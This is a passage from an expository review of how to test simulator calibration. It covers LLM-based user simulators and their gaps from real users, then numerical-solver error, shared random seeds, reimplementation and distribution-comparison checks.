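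Recent models can fail in the opposite way, by varying too little. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models a Norwegian reading test and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be right. Real pupils averaged 69 per cent, while the models averaged between 96 and 99 per cent. Random guessing matched the pupils' scores more closely than any of the models did. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the pupils' scores was 0.52, compared with 0.63 or more for the models and 0.006 for a second group of pupils.

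Balog and Bakken randomly flipped correct answers until the simulated average equalled the real one, but the questions that the simulated pupils got wrong were then almost unrelated to the ones that real pupils found hard. In a more elaborate method, the model noted at most four facts from the text and then answered without seeing the text again. With the best model, this cut the divergence to 0.086, but the correlation between simulated and real question difficulty was only 0.30, compared with 0.41 for random guessing and 0.90 for the second group of pupils. Guessing probably does better because questions with many possible answers are hard for both guessers and pupils.

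### Sorting user behaviour into 500 kinds

Open conversations have no fixed list of answers to count, so comparing distributions of user behaviour requires first sorting that behaviour into categories. Mehri, Laban and colleagues did this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). They took samples of 5,000 coding and writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and AI assistants. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and each simulator then pursued the same goals in conversation with a fixed assistant.

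Another language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, reacted to replies and gave background information. Software converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If real users fall into a cluster often and simulated users rarely do, the simulator is missing that behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence sums up the differences over all the clusters:

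| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on real users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 5,000 conversations on each side and 500 clusters, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 499/(4 × 5,000), or 0.025. The two groups of real users are therefore about as similar as the method can show, and even the best simulators are far from both. UserLM-8b has the best result for writing, but it was trained on WildChat, possibly including some of the test conversations.

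In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It missed terse users who give orders, and it invented enthusiastic ones who exchange greetings and thank the assistant warmly. Choosing randomly between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence for coding to 0.226, because the two models simulate users somewhat differently.

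Mehri and colleagues checked the clusters by showing 15 people three descriptions at a time, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked out the odd one 87 per cent of the time. Changing the clustering method or the number of clusters hardly affected the ranking of the simulators. Comparing the raw conversations instead of the descriptions had a much larger effect. It made every simulator look close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. A developer who calibrated on the raw text would have concluded that the simulator needed little improvement.

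Some of the gap may come from the reference data. WildChat's users talked mainly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, whereas the simulated users talked to a Qwen3.5 model from 2026. People whose assistant makes more mistakes have more to correct. The comparison between two groups of real users can't reveal this effect, because both groups used the old assistants, but running the simulators with those assistants would reveal it. The difference in assistants seems unlikely to explain the invented greetings and thanks.

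### Simulated customers and real ones

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulated users give an accurate estimate of how well an AI agent works. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent looks up orders and arranges exchanges or refunds for an online shop. An automatic check tests whether the agent made the right changes and gave the customer the right information.

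The team first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. From the results they chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted the tasks with the same agent, four tasks each. The calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates:

error = Σ wᵢ · |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

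Here i is the difficulty level and wᵢ is its share of the human attempts. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points.

The overall success rates hide most of this because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. The agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time with simulated users, an average set by design, and 45.2 per cent of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time.

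The gap on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated, because the same five runs were used to define the difficulty levels and to measure the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs, and any error in a measured rate of zero must be an underestimate. Fresh simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap remains. Selection is a less likely explanation for the gap at the 60 per cent level. GPT-4o succeeded on about 68 per cent of all the shop tasks, so the true rate for the tasks selected at this level should be slightly higher than 60 per cent, not lower. However, each level had only three tasks.

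The error also varied between groups. It was 11.7 for white participants who mostly speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of the first group's attempts and 39.4 per cent of the second's, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, so the simulation could not have matched them all.

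Simulated customers used polite words in 39 per cent of their turns, about twice the human rate. When the team told the model to use such words sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. Chance, rather than sensitivity to wording, could account for much of that movement. If the five runs were repeated with the same prompt, a task that succeeds half the time would land on a different level about three times out of four.

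Changing the model that plays the customer gives firmer evidence. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of those with simulated customers but only 24 per cent of those with people. Human customers more often misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would rarely see how an agent handles such confusion.

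### What a judge rewards

τ-Bench can check a database, but many qualities of a conversation have no such test, so developers ask a language model to judge them. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared such judgments of customer-service agents with an automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task. Three people rated 150 conversations. Of those they found satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed, compared with 57.3 per cent of the whole sample. Satisfaction therefore carried almost no information about success. Language models that scored satisfaction agreed closely with the human raters, so they had the same blind spot.

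A judge that saw the agent's actions and was told to check whether the agent had solved the problem did much better. It ranked 25 agents in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents had nearly equal success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness for calibration, because most comparisons are between similar candidates once the obvious failures are gone. Bodhwani and colleagues also found that judges favoured models from their own family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

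Training a simulator on a judge's score and then reporting that score as evidence of realism makes the evaluation circular. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* with ProfileSim, which plays customers receiving sales calls about financial products in China. They fine-tuned a model on real calls and then applied reinforcement learning. Half of the reward measured how well the simulated customer matched an assigned profile. The other half scored each reply for coherence, natural speech, lack of repetition and staying on an assigned business topic.

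The evaluation reused three of these measures, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of natural speech in both training and testing:

| | Part of the reward? | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech, out of 5 | Yes | 4.46 | 4.97 |
| Match to assigned profile, out of 100 | Yes | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| Keeping to the business topic | Yes | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| Average reply, in characters | No | 11.6 | 11.1 |
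| Sales agent's score on rare topics | No | 3.56 | 3.49 |
| Perplexity on real replies | No | 17.52 | 17.49 |

Both large gains are on measures that the training rewarded. Everything outside the reward barely moved.

Li and colleagues had people review 500 samples for each metric, and the reviewers agreed substantially with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.72. This makes it unlikely that the judge was rewarding gibberish, but it doesn't show that people would hear the difference between scores of 4.46 and 4.97, or that replies with top marks resemble those of real callers. The rubric gives marks for fillers, pauses, repetition and self-correction, so a simulator could probably score higher by using them more regularly than people do.

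Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Since it hardly changed, the training probably did not make the simulator much worse at predicting a single reply in a real conversation. However, like SMART's imitation training, the test always continues from real data, so it doesn't show how the simulator behaves over a whole call.

These checks are not enough to show that reinforcement learning made ProfileSim more realistic. The most useful addition would be an oracle baseline giving the scores of real callers, which the published results omit. If real calls average 4.5 for natural speech, a simulator that scores 4.97 has overshot. The same problem applies to reply length and the sales agent's score, because Li and colleagues count lower values as better without reporting the values for real calls. A simulator that answered every question with one unintelligible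 word would do well on both. More independent evidence would also come from a judge that took no part in the training, or from people comparing simulated calls with real ones without knowing which was which.

A milder case of the problem appears in *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026). The paper compares a new simulator, CUE, with several others, including PPol, whose developers had optimised its prompts using the same list of behaviours that underlies one of the measures of naturalness. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the underlying model, PPol scored 0.89 on this measure and CUE scored 0.57. Kantharuban and Mueller called the measure biased in PPol's favour and also compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its success rate with real people. The two rates differed by 34 percentage points for PPol and by 21 for the same model without any persona.

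### Realism or usefulness

One reason to match a simulator to the user population is that its gaps carry over into whatever developers build with it. An assistant trained without curt users may handle them badly, and Mehri and colleagues argue that such gaps bias both training and testing. A well-matched simulator would also serve many purposes, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, argue instead for judging a simulator by the assistant it helps to train. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same underlying model fine-tuned on messages from WildChat.

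Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people tried the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the trained version to the original only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 per cent of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had mostly learned to score well with that simulator, and its reward fell to 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one.

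This experiment supports both positions, since the simulator fine-tuned on human messages was also the more useful one. Personas and real opening messages made the role-playing simulator more useful, but still less useful than the fine-tuned one. A larger underlying model produced better assistants only when the team fine-tuned it on human messages. Unlike the study with 283 people, these further comparisons may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because they rely on WildBench, a benchmark drawn from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

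Simulators that write like real users don't always reproduce how often an agent succeeds with them. In Kantharuban and Mueller's tests on airline and shop tasks, the agent succeeded with 61 per cent of real users. RealUserSim, which takes its personas from real conversations, wrote more like the matching human than a plain Gemini model did, with a similarity of 0.30 against 0.08. But it missed the human success rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 21 for the plain model and 12 for CUE. UserLM-8b, the closest to real users on Mehri and colleagues' writing tasks, missed it by 39 points. It had learned from people chatting freely with an assistant, and matching those users closely is probably poor preparation for playing a customer with a fixed list of requests.

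A simulator's usefulness also depends on its purpose. An unusually difficult simulated customer may be good for training an agent, but it will make the agent's success rate look too low in a test. Agreement with real outcomes should therefore carry the most weight in testing, while a simulator used for training should be judged by how people get on with the finished assistant. Population comparisons are still valuable because they show a developer which behaviours are missing, which a success rate or a preference vote cannot do. They are also cheaper than the measure used by Suh and colleagues, who acknowledge that it requires a study with people, or at least a benchmark of real tasks, and leave the search for a cheaper measure that predicts it to future work.

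### Evaluations in November 2026

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures themselves in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulated user working with an agent on websites, games and documents. The faults included pursuing a different goal, ignoring requirements, approving broken work, stopping early and favouring one agent. A sound measure should score the faulty simulator lower than the normal one.

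Two of the four earlier sets of measures detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some measures gave higher scores to faulty simulators; the best-performing measure from one set, VISTA, almost always did so when simulators approved broken work. Simulated users who accept everything can still be perfectly consistent with their profiles.

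Zhou and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which test whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether the simulated population behaves like the real one, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of a particular person. The set detected all ten faults. However, the same team designed the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell, which weakens this evidence.

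Even so, the new population scores rose when the team made the simulated user stop too early. The normal simulator's conversations were longer than those of real users, so cutting them short brought them closer to the real length. Anyone calibrating on those scores would therefore have kept both errors.

The team then scored six simulators out of 100 on 351 real sessions. Sonnet 5, Terra and Luna are language models that received a profile of the real user:

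| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator leads in all three columns. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained specifically to simulate users, ties for second place on population behaviour but is the worst at ranking agents. In one session, a simulated user called the result "perfect" when an agent delivered the requested logo and banner, and also when another agent supplied only instructions for making them.

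The ranking scores are the least certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its errors could make the two rankings agree more than they should. The comparison also covers only nine agents, or 36 pairs. SimulatorArena ordered 30 of these pairs the same way real users did, and Sonnet 5 ordered 26 the same way, a difference of four pairs.

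## Tests that change the solver, the random seed or the code

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues exposed an artifact in simulated survey answers by shuffling the options, whose order should not affect what people think. Similarly, if a calibrated simulator's fit reflects the process being modelled, it should hold when something irrelevant to that process changes, such as the solver's step size, the random seed or the programming language. If the fit gets markedly worse, or recalibration gives different parameters, the original calibration partly fitted an artifact of the implementation.

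### How solver error distorts the likelihood

The river-flow models showed that a fixed time step can distort fitted parameters. In *Understanding the impact of numerical solvers on inference for differential equation models*, Creswell, Shepherd and colleagues (2024) found that a solver accurate enough for simulation may still be too inaccurate for calibration.

They assume that each observation yᵢ equals the model's prediction gᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood L then depends on the squared differences between yᵢ and gᵢ, divided by 2σ². A program with an approximate solver calculates a slightly different value, L′. At the parameters that generated the data, the difference has an upper limit:

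|L − L′| ≤ Σ [ K²eᵢ² / (2σ²) + K|eᵢ| · |yᵢ − gᵢ| / σ² ]

eᵢ is the solver's error at observation i, and K is the largest factor by which converting the model's state into a measurement can magnify an error. Both terms have σ² in the denominator, so the same solver error can have a larger effect when the measurements are more precise. Each observation also adds to the sum, so a larger dataset raises the limit.

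In a 2023 preprint of the study, Creswell and colleagues also show that solver error lowers the log-likelihood at the true parameters by Σaᵢ²/(2σ²) on average, where aᵢ is the error in each predicted measurement. With 75 observations and an error of 0.01 in each prediction, the loss is 0.4 if σ is 0.1 but 37.5 if σ is 0.01. A loss of 37.5 reduces the likelihood of the true parameters by a factor of about 10¹⁶, so other values that offset the error will fit better.

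### Smooth shifts and jagged surfaces

Creswell and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a weight on a spring:

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F(t)

Here x is the weight's position, m its mass, c the damping, k the spring's stiffness and F an outside force. They generated 75 artificial measurements with k = 1 and σ = 0.01, using a very accurate solver. They then calculated the likelihood for a range of k values, keeping everything else at its true value.

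With explicit Euler and a fixed step of 0.01, the likelihood was a smooth curve with one peak in the wrong place. The team also tried an adaptive solver, which keeps its estimated error below a tolerance set by the user. They loosened the tolerance until the error in the log-likelihood at k = 1 was as large as Euler's. The resulting likelihood curve was also shifted, but it was jagged, with sudden jumps between neighbouring values of k.

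The two solvers behave differently because a fixed-step solver uses the same time points for every k, so its error changes gradually with k. An adaptive solver chooses new time points for each k. When Creswell and colleagues plotted the likelihood over a very narrow range of k, the large jumps occurred where the adaptive solver added or dropped a step, and smaller spikes where the steps moved. The likelihood became more jagged as they made the force change more abruptly.

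Every spike is a false optimum where a search can get stuck. If the prior is flat, the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of sampling plausible parameters, accepts a move that lowers the log-likelihood by c with probability e^(−c). It therefore accepts a false drop of 3 about one time in 20, and a false drop of 10 less than one time in 20,000. In a test with σ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 10⁻³, three such searches each got stuck at a different value near the true one. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ solved the problem. With σ = 0.1, the searches agreed at either tolerance, as the error formula suggests.

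A jagged likelihood surface is easier to detect than a smoothly shifted one, because it shows up in a plot of the likelihood against one parameter and makes searches from different starting points end at different parameter values. With a smooth shift, every search can converge on the same wrong answer. But researchers who see the searches end at different values may conclude that the data can't determine the parameters, and then alter a model that only needed a tighter solver tolerance.

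Hydrologists often use adaptive solvers to reduce fixed-step errors, so Creswell and colleagues also tested one on 200 days of flow in the French Broad River. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, the likelihood was highly jagged for all seven parameters. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and a more powerful solver, it was smooth enough for calibration. Looking at the simulated output is a poor way to choose the tolerance. In the spring example, loose and tight tolerances gave almost identical curves for the weight's movement but very different likelihoods.

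Another remedy in the preprint is to replace an abrupt change in the force with a gradual one, which made the likelihood smooth even at a tolerance of 10⁻³. This changes the model, but sometimes improves it. A vaccination campaign, for example, takes effect gradually.

### A COVID-19 model at two step sizes

In spring 2020, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, estimated how restrictions had slowed the epidemic in Germany. They used an SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered:

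dS/dt = −λSI/N

dI/dt = λSI/N − μI

The ratio of the spreading rate λ to the recovery rate μ, R₀ = λ/μ, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nearly everyone is susceptible. Dehning and colleagues allowed λ to change three times and estimated that it fell from 0.43 per day to 0.25 around 6 March, to 0.15 around 15 March and to 0.09 around 23 March. Their program advanced one day at a time, which is equivalent to explicit Euler with a daily step.

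Creswell and colleagues refitted the model with a step of 0.1 days, after finding that even shorter steps made little difference. The two versions matched the case numbers almost identically, but the daily step gave an R₀ about 10 per cent higher for the period before the first change in λ. Later values were closer together. The dates of the changes hardly moved, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because the priors restricted them to a few days around the government's measures.

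A simple calculation accounts for most of the 10 per cent. According to *Statistical analysis of differential equations*, explicit Euler with step h turns growth at rate r into growth at the slower rate ln(1 + rh)/h. For 2 to 15 March, Dehning and colleagues estimated a net growth rate of 0.28 per day and a recovery rate of 0.12. With a daily step, a rate of 0.28 produces true exponential growth of only 0.247 per day. To match the same growth with the shorter step, the program needs a lower rate:

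| | Daily step | 0.1-day step |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth rate, λ − μ | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Spreading rate, λ | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| R₀ | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Dehning and colleagues gave a 95 per cent interval of 2.4 to 4.7 for the early R₀, and their conclusion that the spread slowed in stages does not depend on the step. The difference matters more if someone uses the fitted value in another program. With a net growth rate of 0.28, infections multiply by 32 in two weeks with the daily step and by 48 with the shorter step.

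The estimate depends on the time step, so anyone who reports or reuses it should state the step too. As with the river-flow models, one could still defend the daily program and its parameters as a single model, since an infected person in it also infects λ/μ others on average.

### Changing the step size

Creswell and colleagues suggest recalculating the log-likelihood at the best parameters with a slightly different step. If the solver is accurate enough, the value should barely change. For a deterministic model, the check takes one extra run. The simulator that rounded waiting times up to the next half minute would fail a similar check. At its fitted rate of 1.39, it matches the real mean of 1 minute, but shortening the step to 0.4 minutes lowers the mean to 0.94.

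The parameters have to stay fixed during this check. If the user recalibrates after changing the step, the new parameters can compensate for the new error, and the score may be as good as before, as it was for the COVID-19 model. A user who recalibrates should therefore compare the parameters as well as the scores. For example, matching the mean wait gives a fitted rate of 1.39 with a step of 0.5 minutes, 1.15 with 0.25 and 1.05 with 0.1. The match is perfect every time, but the fitted rate moves towards its true value of 1 as the step shrinks.

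*The Influence of Numerical Error on an Inverse Problem Methodology* (Nardini and Bortz, 2018) recommends repeating the calibration at several step sizes and comparing the smallest mean squared error reached at each. The paper fits artificial data with a model of material carried along a line, using four numerical methods and seven step sizes. While solver error dominated, shorter steps reduced the mean squared error, which then levelled off near the variance of the measurement noise.

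This method works when solver error makes the fit worse. It would not have exposed the faulty solvers in the river-flow models, because their best scores were about as good as accurate solvers' scores. A low squared error also doesn't guarantee reliable parameters. In Nardini and Bortz's tests with a sharp front between material and empty space, the 95 per cent confidence regions often missed the true parameters when there were many data points. The estimates were close to the true values, but the regions had become too small to cover the remaining solver error.

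The same tests suggest a check that needs no second calibration, which is to look for a pattern in the differences between model and data. The simplest of the four methods blurred the sharp front, so the differences clustered on either side of it. Independent measurement noise would have scattered them at random. Accounting for this pattern often improved the estimates when the noise was small. A wrong equation can also produce a pattern, so the user still has to change the solver to find the cause.

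Recalibrating at several step sizes multiplies the computing time and may be impractical for a climate model. Changing the step size detects errors that depend on it, including those caused by coarse collision checks or by long intervals between data exchanges among a model's components. It doesn't detect a mistyped constant, which has much the same effect at every step size.

### The same random numbers for every setting

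When a simulator is random, one setting can beat another by luck. A common way to reduce this problem is to run every setting with the same seeds, a technique called common random numbers. If X and Y are the scores of two settings, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose the scores of two settings each have a standard deviation of 0.02. With independent seeds, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.028. If sharing seeds gives the scores a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.009. The user would need ten times as many runs with independent seeds to compare the settings as precisely.

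Sharing a seed often produces much less correlation than this. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why for agent-based models, which simulate individuals who act and interact according to rules. Most such programs in epidemiology take all their random numbers from one sequence. If a vaccine prevents one infection, the program no longer needs a random number for how long that infection lasts. The next person gets that number instead, and everyone after that can get a different number too. The runs with and without the vaccine then diverge for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.

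Klein and colleagues prevent this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers, moving every sequence to a known position at each time step, and giving each simulated person a fixed place in each sequence. Infections involve two people, so the program combines a number from each. In a simulation of a treatment for bleeding after childbirth, the method cut the number of runs needed for a given precision on maternal deaths 38-fold when 10 per cent of women received the treatment, but only 3-fold when 90 per cent did. It is most useful for comparing similar simulations, which a calibration does many times near the end of its search. But it may require rewriting the program, and the new code can be harder to use and modify.

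Common random numbers also make it easier to fit the draws themselves. *Gradient-based stochastic optimization methods in Bayesian experimental design* (2012) describes how fixing the noise for the whole search turns a random problem into a deterministic one. The search then finds the best parameters for those particular draws. For example, an epidemic simulator might be calibrated on one seed in which the first patient meets nobody for a week. The search would raise the infection rate to make up for the slow start, and the simulated epidemic would then grow too fast with most other seeds. Better alignment between runs doesn't prevent this, because it makes comparisons more precise only for the seeds in use.

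Using more seeds reduces the problem. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) cites a general result that the optimistic bias in the best score never grows as the sample gets larger.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) reports an experiment with a puzzle-solving program that searches partly at random. A tuner adjusted the program's settings to solve one puzzle in as few steps as possible, using a fixed set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds, and the chosen settings were then tested on 1,000 other seeds. Tuning on one seed gave the best score on that seed, but the improvement did not carry over to the others. Tuning on 10 or 100 seeds was slower but carried over better. A version of the tuner that ran the most promising settings on additional seeds was fast and did best on the new ones. The program was not a simulator, but the experiment isolates overfitting to the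 seeds because only the seeds differed between tuning and testing.

### Scoring the finalists again

The simplest remedy is to keep the best few settings and score them again on seeds that played no part in the search. Suppose a search has tried many settings on the same 20 seeds, and higher scores are better. A single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.022. Over 500 runs, the standard error is about 0.0045. With invented results:

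| Finalist | 20 seeds used in the search | 500 fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.842 | 0.801 |
| B | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| C | 0.831 | 0.803 |

Setting A won the search partly by luck, and B is probably the best of the three. All three finalists' scores dropped because the search had selected them for high scores, and perhaps also because the original 20 seeds favoured every setting. Seeds that favour all settings equally inflate their scores but don't affect comparisons between them. B's new score is still biased slightly upward, because the user chose B for having the best result in the second round. Running B alone on a new batch of seeds would remove this bias. The second round takes 1,500 runs, however many settings the search tried.

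Fresh draws can also show whether a better setting might exist. *Data-Driven Sample Average Approximation with Covariate Information* (2022) takes 30 new batches of 1,000 draws and, for each one, calculates the chosen solution's cost and the lowest possible cost. The differences give an upper confidence limit on how much the chosen solution's cost exceeds that of the best one. This requires a new optimisation for every batch, so it suits problems that a computer can solve quickly.

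Some methods use both old and new seeds during the search itself. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (Pearce, 2019) proposes one that looks for the setting with the best average over infinitely many seeds. At each step, it either reuses an old seed, which gives a cleaner comparison between settings, or tries a new one, which shows whether a result holds more generally.

Rerunning with new seeds is the wrong test for methods that deliberately fit the seed, such as the one in *Trajectory-oriented optimization of stochastic epidemiological models* (Fadikar, Collier and colleagues, 2023). In most programs a seed has no real-world meaning, but in one example from *Trajectory-Oriented Optimization Via Adaptive Thompson Sampling And Grid Refinement* it determines where on a map the first infected person is, so it represents something real but unknown.

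Changing the seed cannot reveal an error that occurs in every run. The waiting-time simulator rounds up with every seed, so its wrong rate of 1.39 would pass this test.

### Writing the program again

A bug that goes unnoticed when the step size and seed are changed may still show up when someone else writes their own version of the program. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) used the term "docking" for testing whether two models can produce the same results. They compared Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads with Sugarscape, a simulated society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had built for other purposes.

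A second team can test a calibration by rewriting the simulator from its description without looking at the original code. The team first runs the new program with the old fitted parameters. If those parameters compensated for a bug, the new program should fit the data worse. Calibrating the new program then shows how far the bug had moved the parameters. Two stochastic simulators seldom give identical numbers even when both are correct, because they use random draws in a different order, so the team has to compare distributions over many runs.

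This test takes the most work of these, and few people do it. *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (2026) notes that researchers have replicated very few of the many agent-based models. It uses two language models to help translate agent-based models from NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based modelling, to Mesa, a Python library.

In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?* (2026), Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues had 17 language models write a predator–prey simulation in Python from a detailed standard description. They checked whether each program ran, then compared its output statistically with that of a validated NetLogo version. The comparison is essential because a program can run without errors and still simulate the wrong thing.

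Language models should make reimplementation much easier, but the new program also has to be independent of the original. A model may copy the original's bugs if it translates the code, or if it works from a written description but has seen the code before. Even independent teams will reproduce an artifact that is part of the description, such as a collision check that runs only every half second and so misses some crashes.

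When two programs disagree, either could be wrong. For example, PufferDrive's version of Waymo's scoring program differed from the original because of a mistake in the new version. Developers need to trace the disagreement to a particular line or rule before they change any parameters.

Checking only the program's answers is sometimes enough. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* describes a 2012 attempt to tune Glucose, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The tuner found settings that seemed to set a new speed record, but they had triggered a bug that made Glucose report that some solvable problems had no solution. When the tuning was later repeated with separate software checking the answers, settings that had looked better and better received the worst possible score. A separate check is much less work than writing a second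 Glucose, but it requires a way to recognise a wrong answer. For a simulator, such checks might include whether water or energy is conserved, or whether two cars ever occupy the same space without a recorded collision.

### Recovering known parameters

Another common test is to simulate data from chosen parameter values and check whether calibration recovers those values. If it doesn't, the fitting program may have a bug, the search may be getting stuck, or the data may not contain enough information to distinguish one parameter from another. Each test requires a full calibration, but running several is better than running one because noise affects every estimate.

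The test can miss an artifact in the simulator if the same code generates the data and fits them. The waiting-time simulator would recover a true rate of 1 from its own data, because the same rounding affects both the data and the simulator's output. Fitting it to exact exponential waits would reveal the error by giving a rate of 1.39. Similarly, an explicit Euler simulator of exponential growth with a daily step recovers a rate of 0.25 from its own data, but gives 0.284 when fitted to exact data with a growth rate of 0.25.

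Nardini and Bortz avoided this problem by generating their data from an exact formula. Where no formula exists, they recommend a very accurate method with very short steps, and warn that the choice of method may still bias the result. They also advise giving the artificial data the same number of observations as the real data, a similar amount of noise and roughly the same parameters, because solver errors depend on all the conditions of the fit. A test with ten noisy observations could succeed even though the same solver would give badly wrong parameters when fitted to a thousand precise observations.

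Even when the artificial data come from an accurate source, that source normally uses the same equations as the simulator. Recovering the parameters therefore shows that calibration works if the equations are right, but it can't reveal a missing process such as groundwater.

### Faults in the labels and the score

These tests can miss bad labels and a bad score, because they leave the reference data and the scoring rule unchanged. Even with new seeds, half the time step and a rewrite in another language, SHRED's scenario generator would still have scored higher when pedestrians were forced to collide, because Waymo's recordings would still have contained the false collisions. Testing recovery from artificial data would not have helped either, since simulated recordings contain no tracking errors unless someone adds them.

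Rewriting the scoring program can expose a coding mistake, such as the bug in the first version of Waymo's score. But two correct programs for an improper score will give the same results, and both will favour the wrong distribution.

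## Tests that compare whole distributions

Changing the step size or the seed can show that a fit depends on the implementation, but not how far the simulated distribution is from the real one. To measure that, the user has to compare simulated and real outcomes on something other than the calibration metric. The comparison can use a single extra number or a neural network trained to find any difference between the two sets of outcomes.

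### Held-out statistics and predictive checks

The comparison that takes the least work uses a held-out statistic, a number not used in the calibration. The user runs the calibrated simulator many times, each time producing a dataset the size of the real one, and checks whether the real value of the statistic looks typical of the simulated values.

A user might calibrate the waiting-time simulator that rounds each wait up to the next half minute on the mean of 200 real waits, ten of which were longer than 3 minutes. At the fitted rate of 1.39, a simulated dataset of 200 waits contains about three that long on average, and only about one dataset in 750 contains ten or more. The simulator therefore fails the check, even though its mean matches the data. A check on the total waiting time would have missed the problem, because matching the mean also matches the total.

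In a posterior predictive check, each simulated dataset uses a different parameter value drawn from the posterior (the distribution of plausible values given the data), so the check accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. As *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* points out, a failure can mean that the model is wrong or that the inference was poor. Passing the check is reassuring only about the statistic that was compared.

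### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

A distance between distributions avoids having to guess which statistic will reveal the fault. If X and X′ are independent simulated outcomes, and Y and Y′ independent real ones, then

energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The formula compares the average gap between a simulated and a real outcome with the average gaps between two simulated outcomes and between two real ones. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For single numbers such as waits, it is twice the amount by which the simulator's expected CRPS exceeds a perfect simulator's.

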